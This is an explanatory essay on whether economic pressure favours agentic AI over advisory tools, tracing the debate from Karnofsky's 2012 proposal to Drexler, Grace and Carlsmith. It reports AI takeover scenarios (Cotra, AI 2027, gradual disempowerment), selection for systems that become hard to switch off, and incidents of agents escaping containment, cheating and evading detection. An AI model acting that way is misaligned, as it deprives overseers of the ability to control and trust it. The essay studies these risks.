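# Do economic incentives push developers toward agentic AI rather than tool-like AI?

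## Tool AI, agent AI and the 2012 dispute

A tool AI works out and displays information or options and leaves every action to a person, while an agent AI pursues an objective by choosing and carrying out actions itself. For example, software that shows a driver the best route is a tool, and a car that drives itself along that route is an agent.

The difference matters to writers on AI risk because they worry mainly about systems that act. If a very capable system acts on a badly chosen objective, people may notice too late to stop it. When a system only advises, a person decides whether to carry out each plan. If useful AI could remain advisory, much of this worry would go away. Whether it will depends partly on economic incentives. Buyers may pay more for a system that does the work than for one that describes how to do it, and a developer that offers only advice may lose those buyers to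 a competitor that offers agents.

### Karnofsky's proposal

The distinction between tool AI and agent AI entered the debate in May 2012 through a charity evaluation. Holden Karnofsky co-directed GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and donors kept asking about the Singularity Institute, a small research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute held that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably maximise a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and that humanity's survival depended on getting this function right. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the Institute had simply assumed its future AI would be an agent.

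His counterexample was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route changes a setting and looks again. The program gains nothing if the user follows its suggestion, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. Karnofsky generalised this into two instruction sets with the same first step:

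- Tool: (1) compute the action A that would maximise a parameter P, given the existing data D; (2) summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well.
- Agent: (1) compute the action A that would maximise P, given D; (2) execute A.

All the intelligence is in step 1, so a programmer who can separate the two steps can have a very intelligent tool. Neither of the tool's instructions tells the machine to make P high in the real world. The tool also works from a fixed data set. If more data would help, it recommends collecting them, and a person decides whether to do so.

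Karnofsky thought such a system was not only possible but ought to be "our default picture" of advanced AI, since practically all software could already run this way. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each. He added, with less confidence, that intelligence seems to involve considering and scoring options before executing any of them.

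The idea had first appeared a year earlier in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a phone call and several weeks of emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who took the Institute's side. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky wrote out his "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a short loop. For each possible action, the program predicts the outcome, scores it against what the user asked for, and keeps the action if it scores higher than the best so far. It then reports the best action. Only the prediction function would have to exceed what people and computers could already do.

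Tallinn answered that adding a second loop around the first would turn the tool into an agent. A trivial "master" program could repeatedly query the predictor for the action that best serves some fixed aim, then carry out that action. Karnofsky conceded that this was probably, though not definitely, easy to do.

Tallinn also raised the economic point in a list of questions, suggesting that if several groups own such systems and compete, each is under pressure to cut the time its system spends "waiting for next human interaction". Karnofsky agreed that this pressure existed but thought it mattered little. He expected the first reckless owner to use the machine to develop superweapons, but thought even that owner would want to read a report and would not want the machine acting freely in the world. He had said earlier that hooking a car up to Google Maps was neither easy nor tempting to any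 reasonable person. Driverless taxis have since made that judgement out of date.

The 2012 essay also treats the choice of an agent as recklessness. It says a programmer who unleashes one to gain power acts out of "shortsighted greed", and it proposes security as the remedy. Both passages describe one rash owner of one decisive machine. They leave out the possibility that thousands of ordinary firms each remove an approval step because it costs them money. Yet Karnofsky describes in the essay how this might happen. He wrote that people could gradually give a tool more freedom to collect data by skipping particular steps of human review once the process had been shown to work.

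### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied within months. He argued that a planning adviser is nearly as hard to make safe as an agent, and that making it safe would take the same specialists. Most of the reply is not about incentives.

Part of the difficulty lies in step 1. No program can score every possible action, so a real planner takes shortcuts, and its proposals depend on those shortcuts as well as on P. Researchers needed some thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves every Rubik's Cube position in at most twenty moves, even though anyone can check a solution move by move. A planner that outdid people at problems like this would have to invent algorithms, which is very different from looking up a route.

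Step 2 is worse because people may be unable to follow or check the system's reasoning. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but it chose that move by searching billions of positions. A system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and biologists might have no way to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. People would have to take such answers on faith. Designers could instead require answers that people can follow, but then the system would optimise the explanation too. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter of how that goes wrong. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and ends their own life, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

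In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong argued that people would have to judge a tool's plan almost entirely by the machine's summary, because an effective plan would consist of many small steps, such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician. He added that designers could not fix the summaries by asking people which ones they liked, since those people would not know what each summary left out. He still considered a tool slightly safer than a free agent.

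Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on these questions, suggested in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* (2014) that designers could have the tool search for a plan rather than for the message most likely to persuade its reader. A plan that would work but sounds repellent would then keep its high score, and the search would not reward disguising it. This is close to what Karnofsky had originally specified. It addresses deception that looks deliberate, but not the other problem, that a reader can fail to notice what an honestly presented plan would do.

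Yudkowsky's reply discusses incentives only briefly. Karnofsky had argued that software naturally makes suggestions to people, and Yudkowsky told him to look for counterexamples. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mix and applies stability control without the driver's. High-frequency trading programs place orders in microseconds. People overlook this software because it seldom shows them anything. Yudkowsky's explanation was that, more often than not, human advice adds too little to justify getting it. The exceptions he found were mostly tasks that machines could not yet do alone, such as proving theorems, where a person suggested an approach and the program carried it out.

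Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later made the economic case at length. Yudkowsky's own examples support a narrower conclusion than "agents win". They are good evidence that firms remove humans where they add little, but they are not evidence that firms want machines with broad aims. Each example acts without approval, but an engine controller follows rules that its designers fixed and will not look for a new way to run the engine if those rules fail.

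Karnofsky later changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once thought AI experts ignored the Institute's warnings, likely because of the tool–agent distinction. But when researchers argued about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he saw none of them use the distinction. His longer personal write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds a technical reason. He now thought an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool because of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training process adjusts it toward those that earn reward. He had also expected people to be able to inspect how a tool reached its answer, but deep learning, which trains large neural networks, seemed to make that extremely hard. He did not give up on tools, but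 he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

Karnofsky's new worry was also economic, but it was about the cost of building a system that waits for people, whereas Yudkowsky's argument was about the cost of using one.

### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom's book sorts future systems into four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. A tool is a system that its designers did not intend to be goal-directed. Goal-directedness here means the degree to which a system consistently steers toward an outcome, including by new routes and in new situations. Karnofsky's definition of a tool is slightly different because it depends on a person deciding whether to act after the system's calculation, rather than on the system lacking goals.

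Bostrom warned that an AI designed without goals may still end up with them. Weak search programs consider options that their programmers roughly foresaw, but a powerful one, told only what counts as a solution, may return an unforeseen plan with unwanted side effects. If a person carries out that plan, the effect is much the same as if an agent had done so. The search could also cause problems before it finishes, because a sophisticated program may plan how to conduct it, and that plan could include acquiring more computing power. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that a tool's best plans will tend to use the AI itself, because a good plan makes the best use of the user's resources and the AI is the most capable of them. Partly for such reasons, *Superintelligence* suggests that an openly agent-like design, with its values kept separate from its beliefs, may be easier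 to predict.

The warning applies to tools that run powerful general searches, and a system can be useful without running one. Grace's example was a program that takes a description of what a person intends to do and describes the main consequences. It selects its output for accuracy, not for its effect on what the person does next.

In the companion notes, *Superintelligence 15*, Grace distinguished goal-directedness from oversight, the ongoing say people have in what an AI does. The strictest oversight keeps a human in the loop, who must approve a step before it takes effect. As people check less often, the system becomes more autonomous, doing and deciding more between human interventions. A system can be highly autonomous without being very goal-directed. Grace imagined an AI that reads scientific papers and writes good popular books indefinitely, without needing anyone's approval or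 steering toward any outcome in the world.

The burden of oversight also varies enormously. A daily check adds almost no burden if the system does a vast amount of work between checks. But work becomes extremely slow if a person must understand every decision about how the system uses its internal resources. Grace noted that even costs that are small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe could be too large for overseen systems to compete with autonomous ones.

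### Language models and AutoGPT

Large language models, which came to dominate AI a few years later, fitted neither side's picture very well. They learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. In its basic form, such a model takes in text and produces text. It looks much like Karnofsky's tool, and it does not even have a P to maximise. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a post from April 2023, revisited the dispute and gave Karnofsky credit for his prediction. A commenter thought both sides had been "fairly wrong", because the models were far more general than the tool camp had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic".

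People with aims wrote much of the text that language models learn from, and to predict such text well a model has to predict what those people would do next. Simulator theory, which the pseudonymous writer Janus set out in 2022, builds on this. A model given the opening of a memo by a general planning a siege continues with the general's next moves, but the same model plans the defence if it is given the defender's diary. On this view the aims belong to the simulated character, and the underlying model has no preference for either side.

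A plan that a language model produces by imitation is only text while it stays on a screen. AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023, connected that text to other software. After the user typed in a goal, the program prompted a language model for the next step, ran the command it returned (such as searching the web or writing a file), stored the result and included it in the next prompt. It then repeated these steps. *AGI prediction* (2023), a blog post from that June, described this loop and gave a 1% chance that people would one day recognise AutoGPT as having all the necessary components of general intelligence, but conceded that such programs were not yet transformative.

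AutoGPT is very nearly the master program that Tallinn described twelve years earlier. The same model could work as a tool, answering questions in a chat window, or as part of an agent inside AutoGPT. "Tool" and "agent" therefore describe a whole system, including the software around the model, and anyone with access to the model can write that software.

Developers have since also used reinforcement learning to train the models themselves to carry out tasks. For example, a model writes some code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and the training strengthens the sequences of steps that succeeded. The ability to act therefore no longer comes only from imitated characters and an outer loop. Karnofsky's 2016 guess was half right. Reinforcement learning did help to produce capable agents, but developers applied it to predictors that were already useful as tools.

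### Three claims about incentives

Because "agent" has meant several things in this dispute, the statement that economic incentives favour agents can mean several things too.

The mildest version of the claim is that economic incentives favour systems that act. Such a system sends the email or runs the code that a tool would only draft, though it may still ask for a person's approval each time.

A stronger claim is that incentives favour systems that act without human approval, because approval takes time and the people who give it must be paid. Yudkowsky's examples of trading programs and engine controllers are evidence for this claim, at least in narrow jobs where people add little.

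The Singularity Institute's original fear depends most on the claim that incentives favour systems with consistent, far-reaching goals of their own. Such systems steer toward the same outcome across many situations and find another route when someone blocks the first. This claim does not follow from the other two claims. A firm can want a system that pays its invoices unsupervised and have no use for one that pursues goals beyond that task. The firm might still get such a system if the cheapest way to train it to work unsupervised also gives it goals that reach further than the job.

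## Why agents are expected to outcompete tools

Yudkowsky's examples of trading programs and engine controllers showed that firms already let software act where people add little. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, turned this observation into a general argument in 2016 and has revised it since. Gwern argues that agents are worth more to their users than tools are, and that they also become more intelligent than tools.

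### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If p is the share of the original time that the accelerated part took, and s is the factor by which that part speeds up, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes 50 minutes of AI work and 10 minutes of human review, so the AI's share of the time, p, is 5/6. An AI ten times as fast would do its part in 5 minutes, cutting the total from 60 minutes to 15, a fourfold speed-up. Even an infinitely fast AI would only cut the total to 10 minutes, all of it human review.

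Dropping the ten-minute review saves little at first, cutting the job from 60 minutes to 50. Once the AI is ten times as fast, it cuts the job from 15 minutes to 5, and at a hundred times as fast, from ten and a half minutes to thirty seconds. The faster the AI gets, the larger the share of time a firm saves by removing the person. Gwern adds that a firm may then accept a replacement that is worse than the person in many other respects.

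Gwern's clearest example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its software becomes. Gwern therefore finds it unsurprising that in 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. No firm in that business can stay profitable with many people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, firms struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

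Amdahl's law applies to the time one job takes. A company that cares more about volume can hire extra reviewers and have the AI start the next job while they check the last one. When the job is processing invoices, for example, the delay may hardly matter. The reviewers' wages still matter, and they become a larger share of the total cost as the AI's work gets cheaper, but the company can weigh them against the cost of the mistakes reviewers catch.

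Chess suggests that people who review an AI's work may eventually catch very little. In "advanced chess", where each player is a person with a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster strength were leaving most of the play to the program but still added a great deal by picking among its suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game. But every chess game has a clear result, so players found out quickly when they had stopped helping. An office that drops its reviewers may not learn for years that they had been preventing a rare and expensive error.

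Review also gets harder as the work gets more sophisticated. In *On Working with Wizards*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, describes how a vague request now produces an impressive result that the user cannot fully check. Ten minutes of review then gives less assurance than it used to, which makes review less attractive to pay for, even where the danger of an unnoticed error has grown.

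Gwern also thinks that buyers accept advice only as a substitute for having the task done for them. A driver who uses directions, for example, would rather arrive without driving. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." These arguments support the claim that incentives favour systems that act without approval, but not the claim about far-reaching goals.

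### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's other, less familiar argument is that a system learns more from less data when it chooses the data itself. The tool Karnofsky described worked from a fixed data set and could only recommend collecting more.

A system that chooses its own training examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where one category gives way to another. If it gets labelled examples at random positions, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to bring its error down to ε, or about a thousand for an error of one in a thousand. If it chooses the positions itself, it can ask for the label at the midpoint of the remaining interval each time. Each answer halves the interval, so it needs roughly log₂(1/ε) examples, or about ten for the same error.

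For some tasks, randomly collected data may contain nothing useful. A recording of random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, because a grip takes a long sequence of precise movements. A system that only studies the recording cannot learn to grip, but one that controls the arm can try its best guess, see how close it came and try again. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, but it needed to play against itself to become superhuman.

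Gwern's essay uses "action" very broadly, though, to include attention (the mechanism by which a neural network focuses on the more relevant parts of its input) and decisions about how long to compute. A route finder could do both and still leave the driving to a person. The examples that threaten the tool proposal are systems that run experiments or search for information, because having a person approve each step would slow their learning.

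The essay also gives what Gwern calls a trivial proof that agents perform at least as well as tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can restrict itself to giving advice, and it performs better when actions help. Gwern adds the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and a horizon distant enough for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern also acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so a developer with a limited budget might still get more intelligence by building the tool.

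In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared a language model to a forklift, which lets a person of ordinary strength outlift a champion. The model, trained to predict text, supplies the intelligence, and its user, a person or an AI agent, supplies the goals. When readers raised Gwern's essay, Barak replied that he expected useful agents and did not think humans must always be in the loop, but that tools and agents specialise. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot like GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, with a light adapter added on top. Training on static data allows trillions of small adjustments, far more than a system could make if it had to act and wait for a reward before each one.

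Gwern's and Barak's views are closer than they look, because Gwern also calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and defends it as the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Later practice has made Barak's adapter look less light. According to an OpenAI insider quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI trains the models for Codex, its software engineering agent, together with their "harness", the instructions and tools through which they act. Practice at using tools is therefore part of how the models learn. Most of their intelligence could still come from prediction. But Barak's reply does not answer the economic argument, because customers still want the task done for them, wherever the intelligence comes from.

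### Carlsmith's incentives premise

The most careful statement of the incentive claim is one step in a longer argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The second is that if people can build what he calls APS systems, they will have strong incentives to do so. An APS system has

- advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion;
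- agentic planning: it makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world;
- strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people and keeping it.

Carlsmith's definition of an APS system differs from Karnofsky's distinction between advising and acting. A self-driving car plans and acts, but it is not an APS system because its model of the world is too narrow. A system that only answers questions could be one if it plans how to find its answers and understands its wider situation. Carlsmith's premise is the closest to the claim that incentives favour systems with far-reaching goals of their own, although he does not require an APS system's objectives to be long-term or constant.

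He gives three reasons for expecting such systems, and puts the most weight on usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning a war involves using a picture of the world to choose actions that lead to a particular result. An AI that could not do this would be far less valuable.

He also thinks available techniques may make APS systems the easier choice even for jobs that do not need them. Companies lack training data for many useful tasks, and the cheapest solution may be to train a general planner that learns new tasks quickly. Finally, planning may arise as a by-product of sophistication. A system trained hard enough to predict text well might start making plans internally, and its designers might not notice.

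Carlsmith counts all three as incentives. In his example, if people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer fireproof ones. By this definition, developers could have strong incentives to build APS systems that nobody particularly wants.

Carlsmith gave the premise 80%. Combined with his 65% for APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, that gives about an even chance of both. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are not very useful together, because specialised systems, or neural networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, can do the work. He distrusted his own intuitions here because people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine will need for a task. For example, they might have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding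 of what is going on around it, but the cars of 2021 had little of that.

Splitting the work among specialised systems does not necessarily avoid creating an agent. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with one program that generates plans, one that predicts earnings, one that predicts whether a panel of people would consider the plan legal and ethical, and one that hands out the sub-tasks. The combined system works to maximise the company's earnings, even though no single program does. People could do some of these jobs, which would be a useful check, but Carlsmith expects pressure to automate those jobs too as the rest of the system gets faster.

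### Training and selection

Carlsmith's point about available techniques depends on how companies train AI. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes a fictional company, Magma, that wants a model called Alex to do scientific research. Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video and to imitate people using a computer. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward Alex for good results on a wide range of difficult tasks, from mathematics puzzles to software and business advice.

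A model can master a single narrow task by memorising tricks. Alex trains on too wide a range of tasks for this to be practical, so training pushes it toward general knowledge that it can use in new situations. Magma, the company training Alex, also deliberately trains it on tasks that require long-range planning, because research requires it.

Cotra assumes that this method keeps working as models grow, that companies race to build the most powerful model they can, and that they take only basic safety precautions. She adopts the last two assumptions to explore their consequences, without claiming that they are true. She concedes that companies might reach the same capabilities with many models that each plan only within a narrow domain, as Eric Drexler has proposed. Her conclusion that Alex would eventually seize power also depends on claims about how Alex responds to reward, but her claim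 that companies will train planners does not.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was less sure what training would select. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he pointed out that training keeps whatever performs well, and that a system seeking influence would perform well as a way to get it. He did not know how often such systems would appear, but thought it "very plausible" that they would by default.

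Selection continues after training, when customers decide which systems to keep. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread faster than others. In his example, a company's AI spends a year writing advertisements from detailed human instructions. It does well, so the company starts asking it just to produce a new campaign, and stops checking its work closely because earlier checks found no problems. Later the company may give it a bank account and the power to hire people. Competitors that refuse to do the same lose business.

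Hendrycks also expects selection to favour harmful traits. A system that will break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never will. A system is also more likely to survive if a company depends on it too much to switch it off easily. Hendrycks assumes intense competition among many developers and users, and accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent it. His argument also requires that harmful traits help a system spread. Customers get rid of systems that they catch stealing from them, so the argument works best for behaviour that customers cannot see or that does not harm them. It applies more directly to autonomy, which customers can see and often want.

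### Handing over decisions because rivals do

Several writers have described how the same competition might affect whole economies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a scenario that begins with a tool. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can let it direct their staff, and companies that do not automate their decisions begin to fall behind. The automated companies then trade mostly with one another, faster than banks or regulators can follow, until people can no longer stop them.

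Critch retells the story twice, first with engineers automated before managers and then with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system would not be enough, because competition would push another company to take the same step.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without supposing that any AI seeks power. They expect firms with strict human oversight to become uncompetitive as AI gets better at decisions about investment and supply. Employers also have a reason to prefer AI because they pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few equivalents for AI. And people have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, which makes employers more dependent on AI.

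Countries face the same pressure as firms. Christiano expected that some states might "really put on the brakes" but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that delegation could become impossible to reverse. Once people had handed their work to about 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from trying to find one.

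*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Each generation of agents does more of the work, and the staff understand less of it. When the staff find signs that the newest agents are working against them, a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps using the agents and humanity loses control. In the other, it slows down and replaces them with systems that people can monitor. Kokotajlo and his co-authors finished the darker ending first, then added the other to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

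These stories show how a series of reasonable decisions could end badly, but not how likely that is. They also depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for taking uninterrupted progress for granted. If progress stalled while people were still better at some important decisions, a firm that kept people making those decisions would have an advantage.

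### The market for replacing labour

Economists usually distinguish automation, in which AI does a task in a person's place, from augmentation, in which it helps the person do it. This differs from the distinction between agents and tools, because a coding agent that works alone for an hour may still augment the programmer who gave it the job. But a system that replaces a worker entirely has to act, so incentives to automate are also incentives to build agents.

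Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that the incentives to build AI that replaces workers, rather than augments them, are stronger than they should be. Workers keep their bargaining power when AI augments them, because employers still need them, but more of the income goes to the owners of the machines when AI replaces them. The people who decide what to build therefore often gain from replacing workers, even though society as a whole may lose. Managers also find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to design a new process that combines the abilities of people and machines.

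Taxes push in the same direction. Brynjolfsson compares two businesses that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The government taxes the profits of both, but it also collects payroll and income taxes on the first one's wages. He argues that private incentives produce too much automation and too little augmentation, and he wants governments to correct the balance. If he is right, the commercial success of agents is weak evidence that they are better for society.

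Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize in 2025, welcome the same incentives. They point out that employers pay workers about $18 trillion a year in the United States and more than $60 trillion worldwide, far more than is spent on software. They accept that AI will mostly assist people while its abilities are limited. But they argue that in the long run, AI that fully replaces workers will be more competitive than AI that assists them, so someone will build it whatever any one company decides.

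Mechanize has a commercial interest in this forecast, because it sells AI developers simulated workplaces for training agents. The wage figures also overstate what developers could earn. If several companies offered AI that could do the same work as people, competition would push its price down toward the cost of running it. The AI companies' customers would then keep much of the $60 trillion.

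## Why the pressure may stop short, and proposals to resist it

AI that does a worker's whole job has to act, but it does not have to be one system with long-run goals of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many bounded systems could together do everything people want from an artificial general intelligence, which would leave buyers little reason to want a single agent.

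### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler argues that customers pay for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that none of these requires every ability. More generally, customers need a way to get new services, and developing a service is also a job that AI services can do. One system interprets the request and asks the customer to clarify it. Others propose designs, build and test them, and monitor the finished product. Drexler calls the whole collection Comprehensive AI Services. It could eventually perform any task, including AI research, although each component would do only its own limited job.

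Drexler gives machine translation as an example of a component that could be extremely capable and still safe. An excellent translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but developers who optimise it for quality and low cost push it to spend all its computation on the text it is translating. Drexler expects the same of the components that develop other AI systems, which "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination."

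Many of these services would be agents by Karnofsky's definition, and Drexler expected competition to make people leave quick decisions to AI in fields like trading and missile defence. But he disagreed with the claim about far-reaching goals. He argued that strategic decisions leave time to think, and that an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so a person can choose among them without falling behind. He expected senior decision makers to keep this authority unless someone forced them out.

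This is more convincing for nuclear strategy, one of his examples, than for an ordinary company. A company's strategy is partly the sum of thousands of small decisions about prices, suppliers and staff. If AI makes all of those, managers may only be able to choose among whatever options remain.

Drexler also suggested a way to reduce the burden of supervision. If a thousand agents each need human advice the first time they meet a new problem, the burden might be intolerable. If they pool their experience, the developer can update all of them after one asks for advice, cutting the human effort per agent to about a thousandth. This works well for recurring problems, but less well for a rare problem that does its damage the first time it occurs.

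He still expected someone to build dangerous agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought that services would make unsafe agents easier to build. He claimed only that economic and military competition do not require such agents.

### When work is hard to divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that services might replace people in most jobs before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that services could compete with unified agents after that. His example was writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it constantly and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how to split this work between a service that understands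 ideas and a service that writes essays.

A unified system might still contain modules, but it would learn what each one does and how they communicate. Ngo expected developers who insisted on designing those connections by hand to fall behind, since systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems with hand-designed parts. He also noted that people use the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need the same faculties, building those faculties once is cheaper than building them separately for each service.

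Even if the work can be divided, something has to coordinate it. Ngo thought that a service that allocated all the others would need broad knowledge of the world and have to follow complex plans for long periods, so it would lose the limits that were supposed to make services safe. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep one. It might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

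Ngo was largely right about shared faculties. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after the report, points out that companies now train one general model and adapt it to each task instead of training a new system from scratch every time. In the post's example, automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion, the same ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion, and an eleventh adds only $1 billion. Specialised versions survive because they are cheaper to run, but they may all share the faults of the model they came from. In 2023, Drexler granted that language models had made general agents easier to achieve than he had thought.

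He still thinks the industry is moving toward his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that systems built from several models have become dominant and that most "agentic" products organise work on a task rather than pursue goals of their own.

Today's teams of sub-agents look something like what Drexler pictured. In a coding product, for example, a lead agent may split a job into pieces, give each piece to a sub-agent with its own instructions, and assemble the results. The sub-agents stop when their pieces are done. But the lead agent often decides how to divide the work as it goes, whereas Drexler imagined components that engineers had defined and tested separately. The lead agent also works toward the whole objective, which makes it a small version of the coordinator that worried Ngo. Drexler also relied on diverse, competing systems to check each other's work, but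 the agents in a team are often copies of one model, which are more likely to make the same mistakes.

### How much agency buyers want

Grace's argument depends on what buyers would tolerate, whereas Drexler's depends on how the work can be organised. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) first points out that "goal-directedness" has several meanings. The dangerous kind is utility maximisation, which the Singularity Institute had expected of advanced AI. A maximiser has a reason to control anything that might help it, which brings it into conflict with everyone else.

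A system can tend to bring about an outcome without being anything like a maximiser. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees, and a cleverer one might also open the windows. A system much closer to a maximiser would renovate the house, buy research and build a mining empire to pay for all this. Grace calls a system a weak pseudo-agent if it makes an outcome more likely but does not look for new ways to achieve it or change itself to pursue it more consistently. Her example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules.

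She then asks why anyone would pay for goal-directedness. Without it, a person has to work out what would achieve the objective and ask the AI for each piece. Buyers want to automate that strategising. Weak pseudo-agents do some of it, though not as well as a maximiser would.

But buyers also suffer from a system's side effects. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous, somewhat less agentic systems should cause smaller problems of the same kind, and their owners will notice those problems. Grace concludes that the most profitable level of agency is probably well below the maximum. She adds that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

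Grace's argument can be put in symbols. Let g be how goal-directed a system is, V(g) its value to the buyer, C(g) the cost of the side effects that the buyer bears, and E(g) the harm to everyone else. The buyer chooses the g that maximises V − C, while the best g for society maximises V − C − E. If the harm to others grows with g, the buyer chooses a g that is too high. Grace concedes that the profitable level of agency is likely to be above the social optimum, though she sees no reason to expect it to be very high.

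Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that the answer depends on how difficult the objective is. They accept that a weak pseudo-agent could drive a car across town. But if nobody has ever achieved an objective, a system that reliably achieves it must use new and strange methods almost by definition, and they expect most of those methods to involve steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder. An AI that places advertisements well enough to win an election may no longer be enough once the other party has one too.

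They agree that people will mostly avoid building systems they know will cause disaster. But they worry that the side effects may stay hidden, or that methods of controlling AI may work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail. In either case, C(g) looks low to the buyer until it is too late.

The reply is strongest for objectives that involve other people, who may resist. A new mathematical proof also takes a strange route to something nobody had achieved, but finding it need not involve power over anyone. Yet agents can misbehave even on limited tasks. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio described recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. Visible failures like these should reduce demand for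 such systems, as Grace expected, but they also show that developers can end up with agents nobody wanted.

### What a human check is worth

A simple example shows where a buyer might stop. Suppose a company's agent makes a mistake in 2% of its tasks. A person can review each task for $20 and catches half of the mistakes. Reviewing a hundred tasks costs $2,000 and prevents one mistake, so review pays only if a mistake costs the company more than $2,000. In general, it pays if

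cost of a mistake > cost of a review / (error rate × share of errors caught)

The company would therefore keep a reviewer for large bank transfers and drop the one who checks restaurant bookings. The threshold rises as agents improve. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, a mistake has to cost more than $20,000 to justify a reviewer. The threshold also rises if the work becomes harder to check. At the original error rate, a reviewer who catches only a quarter of the mistakes is worth paying only if each mistake costs more than $4,000.

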